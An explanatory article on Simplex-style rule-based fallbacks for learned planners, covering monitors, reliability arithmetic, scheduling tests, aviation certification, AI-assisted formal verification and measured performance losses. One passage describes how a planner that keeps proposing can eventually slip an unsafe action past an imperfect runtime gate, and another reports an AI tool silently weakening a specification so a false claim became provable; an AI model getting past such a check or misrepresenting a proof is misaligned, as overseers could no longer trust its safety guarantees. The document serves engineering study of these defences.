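# Simple rule-based controllers as fallbacks for learned planners in safety-critical systems

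## What is a rule-based fallback for a learned planner?

A rule-based fallback is a simple controller with fixed rules that takes over a machine or service when the more capable program that normally runs it becomes unsafe, late or unreliable. Engineers use such fallbacks mostly in safety-critical systems, which lecture notes from Brown University define as systems whose failure can cause serious harm or death, such as cars, robots, medical devices and power plants.

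The program normally in charge is a planner, a controller or a mixture of both. A planner works out a course of action over time, as a navigation app does when it picks a route. A controller turns a goal into commands from moment to moment, as cruise control does when it adjusts the throttle to hold a set speed. Engineers do not strictly distinguish the two words. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses "controller" for everything from interpreting the sensors to moving the machine.

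Either component can make its decisions by rule, by optimisation or by learning. In home heating, for example, a rule-based thermostat turns the boiler on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. An optimised system uses the weather forecast and tomorrow's hourly energy prices to calculate the cheapest schedule that keeps the rooms warm. A learned system uses patterns that a training program found in months of data about when people got up, went out and turned the dial. Nobody wrote those patterns as rules, and they are hard to read from the trained system. A learned planner is a component, trained from data, that normally chooses the actions, route or schedule. Optimised planners share many of its problems, because a solver can also run out of time or work from a bad forecast.

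A learned planner can give an unsafe plan, such as leaving the heating off through a night of hard frost. It can fail to give a plan in time because the computation stalls. Or it can meet conditions unlike those in its training data, such as a cold spell worse than any the house has had. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how these failures arise in neural networks, the numerical models behind most learned planners. Small malicious changes to a camera image, invisible to people, can make a network return a wrong answer with very high confidence. Answers come late because the chips and software libraries that run the networks are tuned for average speed rather than the worst case. A network on a real road also often faces objects that its training images did not contain. Unfamiliar conditions are probably the most difficult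 problem, since the plan may arrive on time and look like any other.

Many heating systems already have a rule-based fallback. A frost thermostat turns the boiler on when the temperature falls below about 5 °C, regardless of the schedule. Its rule doesn't factor in comfort or price, but it keeps the pipes from bursting as long as the thermometer and boiler work.

### How the Simplex architecture works

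The best-known design for joining a planner to a fallback is the Simplex architecture. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Verifying a controller means establishing before use, ideally by mathematical proof, that it meets its safety requirement. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues) calls the three parts the "advanced controller", "baseline controller" and "switching logic". In learned systems, these are the learned planner, the fallback controller and the monitor.

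The fallback can be very small. Maderbacher and colleagues built one for two connected water tanks. Neither tank may fill above 0.8 metres, and if the right-hand tank drops below 0.12 metres, it must be back at 0.3 metres within 30 units of time. Their fallback starts filling when the right-hand tank falls below 0.35 metres and stops when the left-hand tank rises above 0.7 metres. They ran it alongside several deliberately crude advanced controllers for 500 control cycles each. One of these controllers never let any water in, so on its own it would have let the right-hand tank drain.

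Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, sets out the decision cycle with an even barer example. A dot moves along a line towards a wall 50 metres away, and has to get close to the wall quickly without hitting it. The complex controller, in the planner's role, always orders full speed, 1 metre per second. The fallback always orders a stop, and from full speed the dot needs 3.5 metres to halt. If the cycle repeats once a second, each round goes like this:

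1. Sensors measure the dot's position, and the software updates its model of the world.
2. The planner and the fallback each compute a command from that model. Both do so in every round, so the fallback's command is always ready.
3. The monitor predicts where the planner's command would take the dot, and checks whether the fallback could still stop it from there.
4. The monitor sends one of the two commands to the motor and records its choice in the model.
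5. The dot moves, and the sensors measure again.

At 45 metres, one more second of full speed would take the dot to 46, and it could still stop at 49.5, so the monitor lets the planner's command through. At 46 metres, one more second would take the dot to 47, and it would stop at 50.5, beyond the wall. The monitor therefore selects the fallback, and the dot stops at 49.5. The switch happens 4 metres from the wall, before anything has gone wrong, because the monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the dot in time after one more command from the planner. Engineers use the term "recoverable set" for the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Computing that set is much harder for a real vehicle than for the dot.

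Control can also return to the planner. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the monitor reconnects the neural network once the state is safe again. Switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable, so designers often set a stricter threshold for returning to the planner than for leaving it.

For some tasks, the monitor can check the planner's answer directly. Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with Simplex, gives the example of sorting a list in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The example pairs a fast, unverified sorting program with a slow, verified one. A protective layer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If the fast program finishes before a timer runs out and a quick pass through the list confirms the order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the slow program sorts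 the list. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

Such a check is seldom possible for a moving machine, because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is the right one. Sha therefore proposes a weaker test (step 3 above), which rejects any command that might carry the system out of the region where the simple controller can keep it stable and accepts every other command. The test doesn't require knowing why the planner chose a command, so it is also useful in unfamiliar conditions. It does depend on good measurements. Crenshaw notes that an early Simplex demonstration, which kept a rod balanced upright on a moving cart, could not have coped with a faulty sensor.

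### Why the fallback can be worse than the planner

A fallback has to meet the system's safety requirement, but it doesn't have to match the planner's performance. The standard example is power steering, which appears in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides. The driver must be able to steer even without power, which is the safety requirement, and steering should be easy, which is the performance requirement. A mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels meets the safety requirement, and a motor makes steering easy. If the motor fails, the steering wheel becomes heavy, but the driver can still turn the car.

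The comparison is inexact because the mechanical link in a car with power steering is always engaged, so no monitor is needed to activate it. The link also has a limited future, since Bosch describes steer-by-wire systems without one. In those cars, another component has to meet the safety requirement.

The Boeing 777 airliner comes closer to having a true pair of controllers, though neither is learned. According to Sha, the normal controller is complex software that Boeing wrote for this aircraft to optimise handling over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the older Boeing 747. Engineers understood these laws well, and they had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable, so that a handover is always possible.

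*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), written from within Boeing, describes flight controls with three modes: Normal, Secondary and Direct. In Secondary mode the same flight computers keep issuing commands, but the aircraft loses functions such as envelope protection, which deters the pilot from exceeding preset limits, for example by making the control wheel heavier in a steep bank. The aircraft can fly for a long time in this mode, but it may not start a new flight. In Direct mode the electronics that drive the control surfaces no longer act on the flight computers' commands. Unlike in the dot example, the computers switch to Secondary mode when enough equipment has failed, for instance when all data on the aircraft's movement through the air are lost. Bartley mentions no test of whether the normal controller's commands are unsafe. The 777 is therefore a good example of a fallback that gives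 up comfort and protection but keeps the aircraft flyable, and a weaker example of a Simplex monitor.

A rule-based fallback requires engineers to separate what the system must do from what it would be nice for it to do. Crenshaw writes that Simplex is useless where they cannot. The separation is easy for steering. It seems harder for ambulance dispatch, because a slow but orderly schedule can lead to deaths, which makes speed a safety requirement as well as a performance goal.

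### Replacing the planner, altering an action, stopping the system

"Fallback" can mean several kinds of intervention. Suppose a learned planner on a motorway selects a lane change into a gap that is too small.

One response, the classic Simplex design, is to replace the planner. The monitor switches the steering and brakes to a simple controller that keeps the car in its lane and at a fixed distance from the car in front. The planner has no influence until the monitor restores it.

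Another option is to change only the single action. A filter, often called a shield, blocks the lane change and leaves the planner in control of everything else. No second controller has to drive the car, but the filter must have an acceptable substitute for every action it blocks. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, using a shield for local violations and a full handover when the assumptions behind the planner no longer hold.

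The car can also stop. Stopping is easy to confuse with replacing the planner, because many simple controllers do little except stop the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues include emergency braking and a drone's safe hover among their examples of a safe controller. But bringing a car to rest on the hard shoulder takes several seconds of steering and braking, whereas shutting a system off takes no further control. Brown University's notes list shutting off separately from switching to another component and from alerting a human operator. For an automated vehicle, engineers call the stable stopped state the minimal risk condition. An airliner in flight has no such state, so the 777 needs a controller to fall back on.

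### From software upgrades to learned planners

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need with a factory whose research department improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant. The change never reached production because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down, and the line manager didn't want that to happen again.

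The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that an upgrade has no effect if engineers install it on a minority of the computers, because the others outvote them, while a bug in an upgrade installed on the majority makes the system fail. They proposed letting the old and new programs behave differently, as long as both satisfy the same safety requirement. An aircraft's oxygen mask, for example, is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but both keep the passengers alive. New code could then run the plant while old, well-understood code stood by.

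*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a chip manufacturing process. The best-known account of the idea is Sha's 2001 article, which also gives a simple formula relating reliability to complexity and effort. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarize that article and describe a laboratory where anyone could send in new control software over the web to balance a real rod. Users could include deliberate bugs and watch the system take back control before the rod fell. The slides also place neural networks on the complex side of the design because such networks are difficult to verify.

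Every time a learned planner is retrained, it becomes, in effect, a new and unverified program. This is a large part of the appeal of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by checking it and intervening while it runs instead of proving every component correct beforehand. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate, backed by a certified fallback, that admits, modifies or rejects proposals from any planner, whether a trained policy, a language model or an optimiser. If the safety argument depends only on the gate and the fallback, engineers can replace the planner without repeating the argument.

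Wan and colleagues also show how easily that promise can fail. A gate might wrongly admit 5% of unsafe proposals while the planner keeps proposing until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is 0.40 within ten tries and 0.92 within fifty. Their remedy is for the gate to certify a set of safe actions before it receives any proposal.

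Production cars now use this pairing. In January 2026 NVIDIA described the driver-assistance software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned system that does the core driving, alongside a "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. TechDefused reports that a separate evaluator determines which of the two is active at any moment. It also reports that the classical stack took five to seven years to develop and mirrors what the learned system does, so this fallback is traceable but not simple.

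## Why are simple fixed rules easier to certify and explain?

Certifying a controller means convincing an outside authority, with evidence, that it meets its safety requirement. This evidence is easier to produce for a small set of fixed rules, mainly because there are fewer places for a mistake and engineers can often calculate the worst case instead of estimating it from sampled cases.

### How complexity and effort affect reliability

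Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building several different versions of a piece of software makes it more robust. The argument starts from three postulates, listed in the University of Illinois lecture. First, more complex software is harder to make reliable, other things being equal. Second, some bugs are much harder to remove than others, so developers fix the obvious ones quickly but may never find the last few. Third, budgets are finite, so effort put into one version is not available for another.

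A simple formula fits the first two postulates:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a component runs for a time t without failing. C is its complexity, E is the effort put into building it, and k is a scaling constant. The failure rate is kC/E, so doubling the complexity doubles it and doubling the effort halves it. Each extra unit of effort therefore reduces the failure rate by less than the one before.

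Suppose one component has a failure rate of 0.1 a year, so it runs for ten years on average before failing. Its reliability, or chance of getting through the first year, is e^(−0.1), about 0.905. A team could instead spend the same total budget on three versions that vote. Each version then gets a third of the effort, so its failure rate triples to 0.3 and its reliability falls to 0.741. The vote comes out right if at least two versions work, which has a probability of 3 × 0.741² − 2 × 0.741³, or about 0.833, so the three versions together are less reliable than the single one.

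The team could instead split the budget equally between the full component and a backup with a tenth of its complexity. The full component's failure rate doubles to 0.2, which gives a reliability of 0.819, while the backup's rate is 0.02, which gives 0.980. The system fails only if both fail, so its reliability is 1 − (1 − 0.819) × (1 − 0.980), or about 0.996.

| Design, all with the same total effort | Reliability after 1 year | Reliability after 15 years |
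|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.905 | 0.223 |
| Three voting versions | 0.833 | below 0.001 |
| Full component with a simple backup | 0.996 | 0.754 |

After 15 years, the full component in the last row has about a 5% chance of still working. So most of the 0.754 comes from the backup running alone, which keeps the system safe but provides poorer service.

The calculation for the pair assumes that the two components fail independently and that the switch between them is perfect, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If the monitor hands over successfully in only 95% of cases, the chance of failure in the first year rises from 0.36% to 1.2%. If instead the handover always works but one in ten of the full component's failures also disables the backup, the chance rises to 2.1%. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe a dependent failure of this kind, the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket whose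 backup navigation unit had shut down for the same reason as the active one. The calculation also leaves out the monitor, which somebody has to build and verify from the same budget.

The case against voting depends on the choice of formula. If the failure rate fell with the square root of the effort instead, both postulates would still hold, but the three voting versions would reach 0.932 and beat the single component. The pair with a simple backup would still do best, at 0.998. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, defends diversity as a protection against uncertainty and points to its use in aircraft controls and nuclear plant protection. But according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), correlated and design-level faults are common in learned components, and running several copies or versions gives little protection against them. The paper recommends pairing components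 that use different algorithms or sensors, which is the idea behind Simplex.

The model also doesn't define complexity. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish between the complexity of the problem, the complexity of the program and the amount of computation required. The distinction matters for a neural network because its program can be a short sequence of multiplications and additions, which would rate as simple if measured by lines of code. A fallback is simple in a more useful sense because it solves an easier problem, such as stopping a car rather than driving it well through traffic.

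### Certifying a schedule by arithmetic

Engineers can prove with a short calculation that some rules will always meet their deadlines, which is stronger evidence than an estimated failure rate.

A control computer often runs several tasks on one processor, and each task comes round again after a fixed period. Rate-monotonic scheduling is a dispatching rule for such tasks: the task with the shortest period always goes first, and it interrupts any task with a longer period. Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, published the test for this rule in 1973. For each task, divide the run time by the period, then add up the results to get the utilisation U, the share of the processor's time that the tasks need. If there are n tasks, they all meet their deadlines whenever

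U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The limit is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows.

Suppose a vehicle's computer checks the wheels for 1 millisecond every 4 milliseconds, the battery for 1 every 5, and the motor for 2 every 10. The utilisation is 1/4 + 1/5 + 2/10 = 0.65. This is below 0.78, so the computer meets every deadline.

The test works because Liu and Layland showed that a task takes longest to finish when it becomes ready to run at the same moment as every higher-priority task. If it meets its deadline then, it always will. In the example, the wheel check runs during the first millisecond, the battery check during the second, and the motor check during the third and fourth. The motor check still finishes 6 milliseconds before its deadline, so a certifier doesn't have to examine any other timing.

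The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every task with a hard deadline repeats at a constant interval.
- Each run only has to finish before the next one is due.
- No task has to wait for another task to start or finish.
- Each task's run time is constant, or has a known maximum.
- Irregular work, such as start-up or recovery from a failure, has no hard deadline of its own.

Under the last assumption, the test doesn't cover a fallback that starts computing only after the planner fails, because that is irregular work with a hard deadline. The test does cover a fallback that computes a command in every cycle, like the one that stops the dot before the wall, because that is an ordinary periodic task.

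Tasks can exceed the limit and still meet their deadlines. In one of Liu and Layland's examples, one task needs 1 unit of time every 2 and another needs 2 units every 5. Their combined utilisation is 0.9, above the limit of 0.83, but both always finish in time. Liu and Layland also proved that another rule, which always runs the task with the nearest deadline, can use all of the processor's time without missing a deadline. The proof is possible because a stated rule determines the order of the tasks. A scheduler that learned its ordering from data has no such utilisation test, so engineers would have to check its choices one by one or limit them with a rule that they can analyse.

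### What aviation certification requires

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The requirements increase from E to A, and three of them are easier to meet with fixed rules than with learned planners.

One demand is traceability. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and be able to follow the links in both directions. This makes it easy to spot code that isn't linked to any requirement.

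Another is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* sets out the requirement at each level. Suppose the frost thermostat's rule turns the boiler on if the temperature is below 5 °C or the thermometer has failed. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test with a cold reading does that. Level B also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the developers add a test with a warm room and a working thermometer. Neither test involves a broken thermometer, so a mistake in that half of the rule could go unnoticed. Level A also requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own, so the developers add a third and final test, with a warm room and a failed thermometer.

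Developers must also establish the longest time that the software can take to run, which the scheduling test requires. Fixed rules make this easier because engineers can write them in a restricted programming language. *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design* (Pike, 2016) explains that a general-purpose language can express any computation, so no automatic procedure can determine, for every program in it, whether the program will ever finish. A restricted language such as Lustre guarantees limits on memory and run time, and real-time controllers seldom need more than it offers. Pike's team of three engineers built languages of this kind and used them to write a drone autopilot, reaching the first release in eighteen months. Security experts with full access to the source code then searched the drone for vulnerabilities and mostly found none.

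Neural networks meet these demands poorly. A network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the outputs match the training data. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to trace individual weights to the functions they serve, so the weights can't be linked to requirements. Full code coverage is easy to achieve but means little, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case where one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code. A network that recognises runway signs could therefore reach full coverage with a single photograph, whereas the thermostat's one rule needed three tests.

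DO-178C lets developers put data that changes how a program behaves in a configuration file, provided they verify all the behaviour that results from it. That is practical for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible when the file holds the weights of a large network.

One proposed approach certifies a network at Level D, where a failure has only minor consequences and several of the requirements that are awkward for networks don't apply. The network must finish training before it enters service and must not learn in flight. The standard therefore allows learned components on an aircraft, but not in roles where a failure could be catastrophic. A rule-based fallback can fill those roles. Whether an authority then relaxes its requirements for the planner depends on the rules for crediting a fallback.

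### What "explainable" means for a controller

After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the machine did what it did. Here, a decision is explainable if the investigator can recompute it from the recorded inputs and name the rule that produced it. For example, if the record shows the dot's position and speed when the monitor selected the fallback, anyone with the record and the rule can repeat the monitor's calculation by hand and confirm that one more second at full speed would have left too little room to stop.

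If engineers have kept a neural network's weights and inputs, they can usually run it again and get the same output. But the computation is a very long list of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "the gap was too small". *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) points out that if nobody can review a model's assumptions, it is hard even to define what an assessment of its reliability should assess. The paper doesn't dismiss neural networks for this reason, because for most of their tasks no simpler model does the same job. This lack of simpler alternatives is much less of a problem for a fallback, because its designers give it a smaller job.

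Fixed rules lose much of this advantage as their number grows. A set of rules with 30 yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion possible combinations. An investigator can still find out which rule applied in a particular case, but nobody can foresee every conflict between the rules by reading them beforehand. *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, 2017), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes simple controllers with strict requirements about what must always or never happen as ideal for formal proof. But it also describes how to reconstruct a specification for existing programs "for which complete understanding is lacking". Handwritten logic can become as hard to understand as learned logic. The classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which took five to seven years to develop, is probably more like those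 programs than like a simple controller.

Even very short code can surprise an expert. Pike gives an example based on a real bug that appeared when the team moved an autopilot written in C to a different type of chip. The program stores 10 and 250 in one byte each, subtracts 250 from 10, and tests whether the result is greater than zero. C does the subtraction in a larger format and gets −240, so the test is false. If the programmer first stores the result in a single byte that can't hold negative numbers, −240 wraps round to 16 and the test is true. A reviewer could easily miss the difference, although an investigator could explain either result completely.

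A rule can also be clear and wrong. Pike describes a drone whose designers assumed that no flight plan would have more than a small fixed number of waypoints. The assumption was reasonable, but the software never checked it, so a longer plan could overwrite other parts of the memory. Similarly, a frost thermostat in a warm hallway will apply its rule correctly while the pipes freeze in the loft. Explainability helps mainly after such a failure, because engineers know which rule to change and can check the new version. With a neural network planner, they have to retrain it and hope that the new weights fix the fault without introducing another.

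### Cheaper proofs and what they establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program satisfies a precise specification for all inputs, while tests can cover only some of them. Until recently, it was too expensive for most software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Another example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

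AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* why language models suit this work. A model may write nonsense, but a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

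By October 2026, formal verification had reached a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested programs would not crash on any input below a set size, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

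The guarantee covers only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, for programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The libraries may still have other bugs. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used and harder to model. AI models did that work with guidance from human experts. Both projects verified the compiled code, so their results don't depend on the compiler being correct.

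This helps fallbacks, which are usually small programs with a clear purpose. In Sha's formula, cheaper proofs mean more effort for the same money. If the same money bought ten times as much effort, the single component from the earlier example would reach a reliability of 0.990 after a year, and the pair would reach 0.99996. Dependent failures would then be the main concern, because if one in ten of the full component's failures still disabled the backup, the pair's chance of failure would be about 0.2% instead of 0.004%.

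That calculation assumes that proofs make both components more reliable, which is only partly true for a learned planner. Engineers could prove that the planner's code never crashes, always finishes in time and carries out every multiplication correctly, and the planner could still steer a car into a gap that is too small. The mistake would be in the weights, and a proof about the code doesn't show that the weights lead to safe driving.

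To prove the planner safe, engineers would need to define safe behaviour precisely in terms of the planner's inputs, such as camera images. Nobody knows how to write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers use a learned system. They would also need an accurate model of the road and everyone on it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that, for any software, a proof checker can't check whether the model matches the real system or whether the specification expresses what people want. It reports that when leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing programs, the descriptions scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

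A specification can also be empty, meaning that its assumptions can never hold. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, an AI tool had to formalise the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The tool silently restricted x to whole numbers, and no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof that a car always stops in time would be just as worthless if it assumed brakes stronger than any car has. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but, for similar reasons, is little reassured to hear that a system has been formally verified.

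Somebody therefore has to compare the specification with the real machine, and a simple fallback makes this easier even when proofs take little effort. For the dot, the only requirement is never to hit the wall, and the main assumption is its stopping distance, so a reviewer can check the specification by measuring the track and testing the brakes.

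## How much performance do simple rules give up?

The loss depends on the task. A one-line rule is optimal for some scheduling problems, but for others it can produce a schedule almost twice as long as the best one. The system loses performance only while the fallback is in control, so even a large loss may be acceptable if handovers are rare.

### Why the best next step can make a poor plan

Many simple rules are greedy, meaning they take the option that looks best now and never revisit the choice. This can go wrong when an early choice uses up something a later one needs. For example, a driver who takes the emptiest road at every junction may end up across a river from their destination.

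The loss is easy to calculate in scheduling. List scheduling is a dispatching rule for several identical machines. Whenever a machine is free, it takes the first ready job on a list, which might be ordered by priority or arrival time. The usual measure of performance is the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes.

Suppose a workshop has three machines, six jobs that take one hour each, and a three-hour job at the end of the list. The machines finish the six short jobs in two hours. One of them then starts the long job and finishes it at hour 5, while the other two stand idle. A planner that looked at the whole list would start the long job immediately and give three short jobs to each of the other machines, so all the work would finish at hour 3.

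The mathematician Ronald Graham proved in 1966 that the rule never does worse than this in relative terms. With m machines,

makespan ≤ (2 − 1/m) × the shortest possible makespan

The limit is 1.5 for two machines, 5/3 for three, and 1.9 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of machines grows. The workshop, with three machines, reaches its limit exactly.

The proof is short if no job has to wait for another to finish. The last job to finish starts at time s and takes p hours. Every machine is busy until s, because a free machine would have taken that job earlier. The m machines have at least m × s + p hours of work in total, so a perfect plan needs at least s + p/m hours. It also needs at least p hours, because one machine must do that whole job. The rule takes s + p hours, which equals (s + p/m) + (1 − 1/m) × p. The first part is at most the length of a perfect plan, and the second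 is at most 1 − 1/m times that length, so the rule takes at most 2 − 1/m times as long as a perfect plan.

The limit also holds when some jobs have to wait for others, although Graham found that adding a machine can then lengthen the schedule.

The rule doesn't need to know how long the jobs are or what comes later on the list, whereas the perfect plan uses all of that information. The limit is therefore a competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of a method's makespan to that of the best plan made with full knowledge of the future. It also caps how much any learned planner could improve on the rule. With three machines, even a perfect planner could shorten the rule's makespan by at most 40%, and engineers know this before training a planner.

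### Better rules and an unbeatable one

A slightly better rule, longest-job-first, can remove much of the loss by starting the longest jobs first. In the workshop, it starts the three-hour job immediately and finishes everything at hour 3, the earliest possible time. Graham showed that the rule's makespan is never more than 4/3 − 1/(3m) times the optimum.

The longest-job-first rule can still miss the best plan. Suppose two machines have jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. The rule gives each machine a three-hour job and then a two-hour job, so both are busy until hour 5, and one then does the last job and finishes at hour 7. The best plan puts both three-hour jobs on one machine and the three two-hour jobs on the other, and finishes at hour 6. The ratio of 7/6 is the worst possible for two machines, so a perfect planner could save at most a seventh of the time. With any number of machines, it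 could save at most a quarter.

The improvement requires knowing the length of every job before the first one starts. A factory may have that information in the morning, but an ambulance service can't sort its calls in advance because it doesn't know which ones will come.

Shortest-job-first is optimal for one common goal, minimising the sum of completion times on a single machine. With jobs of 1, 2 and 6 hours, it finishes them at hours 1, 3 and 9, a total of 13. The reverse order finishes them at hours 6, 8 and 9, a total of 23.

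No order gives a lower sum of completion times than shortest-first. Any other order, unless it differs only in how it arranges jobs of equal length, has a longer job directly before a shorter one. Swapping those two makes the shorter job finish earlier by the length of the longer job, and the longer job finish later by only the length of the shorter one. No other completion time changes, so the sum falls.

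If all the jobs are there at the start and their lengths are known, no learned planner can beat shortest-first at reducing the average wait, for example for people in a queue. But the rule can be poor for a factory that wants to close early. The workshop's original list was also in shortest-first order, and it produced the worst makespan that Graham's limit allows.

### How much energy learned control saved

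Engineers have to measure the loss on an ordinary day, because a worst-case limit gives little idea of it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) measured it at the cooling plants of two commercial facilities. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by taking actions and receiving a reward, in this case for using less energy.

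The rules came from Trane, which supplies building-management systems. They determined when to turn equipment on and off and set the target temperatures and flow rates. Every five minutes, the learned controller evaluated about 100,000 combinations of these settings and discarded any it predicted would break a limit, such as one on water temperature. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy forecast, after allowing for uncertainty.

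The two controllers ran on alternating days for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and demand. The team excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the result, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the 9% saving at a university campus and the 13% saving at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

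Some of the saving came from a trade-off between machines. The learned controller sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the rules did. This increased the towers' power use, but the colder water they supplied reduced the chillers' power use by more. A rule that keeps each machine efficient on its own would not achieve this saving.

The savings over the rules were largest in cool weather with low demand. They shrank when it was hot and the equipment was running near capacity, probably because there were fewer choices left to make. This is encouraging for a fallback, since the rules gave up least when the plant was under the most strain.

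Engineers had retuned the rules before the trial, so the learned controller was compared against a fairly strong baseline. However, the team fixed software during the trial, used handwritten rules for some of the learned controller's decisions, and tested only in the months between hot and cool weather. Two sites are also too few to predict the saving in a typical building.

The loss is even smaller for a fallback because it runs only part of the time. A 13% saving means the rules use about 15% more energy than the learned controller. If the plant ran on its rules 2% of the time, its total energy use would rise by only about 0.3%.

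Simulations have produced larger gaps. In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) simulated data centres with two types of cooling system in two climates. Their learned controller used 18% to 26.6% less total power than conventional control. Each action was first checked against a model of heat flow in the hall and changed only as much as needed to prevent overheating.

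These percentages refer to the whole data centre, while the ones from the commercial buildings refer only to the cooling plant. Wang and colleagues put cooling at more than 40% of a data centre's electricity. If cooling used 40% in their simulations, the savings would be 45% to 67% of the cooling energy, several times what the field trial found.

Much of that difference may come from the baseline. The conventional controller only had to hold the temperature at a set level, well below what the servers could tolerate, while the learned one also had to save energy. A better rule might have saved some of that energy without learning. The field trial is therefore better evidence of how much performance well-tuned rules give up.

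### How a planner built around rules won a driving contest

A planner built mainly from rules beat learned planners to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a contest based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The recordings are turned into 15-second simulated scenarios in which each planner drives one of the cars.

*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) describes the winning entry, in which a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed did the driving and a neural network corrected the more distant part of its planned path. The correction improved the contest score for how closely a plan matched the human driver's path, but it made almost no difference to how well the car drove.

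At each step, PDM-Closed works as follows:

1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It makes 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, one metre to its left and one metre to its right.
4. It simulates each plan for four seconds.
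5. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and selects the best.
6. If even the best plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

The speeds in each plan come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. PDM-Closed sets a to 1.5 metres per second squared and δ to 10. When both cars are moving at the same speed, s* is 1 metre plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

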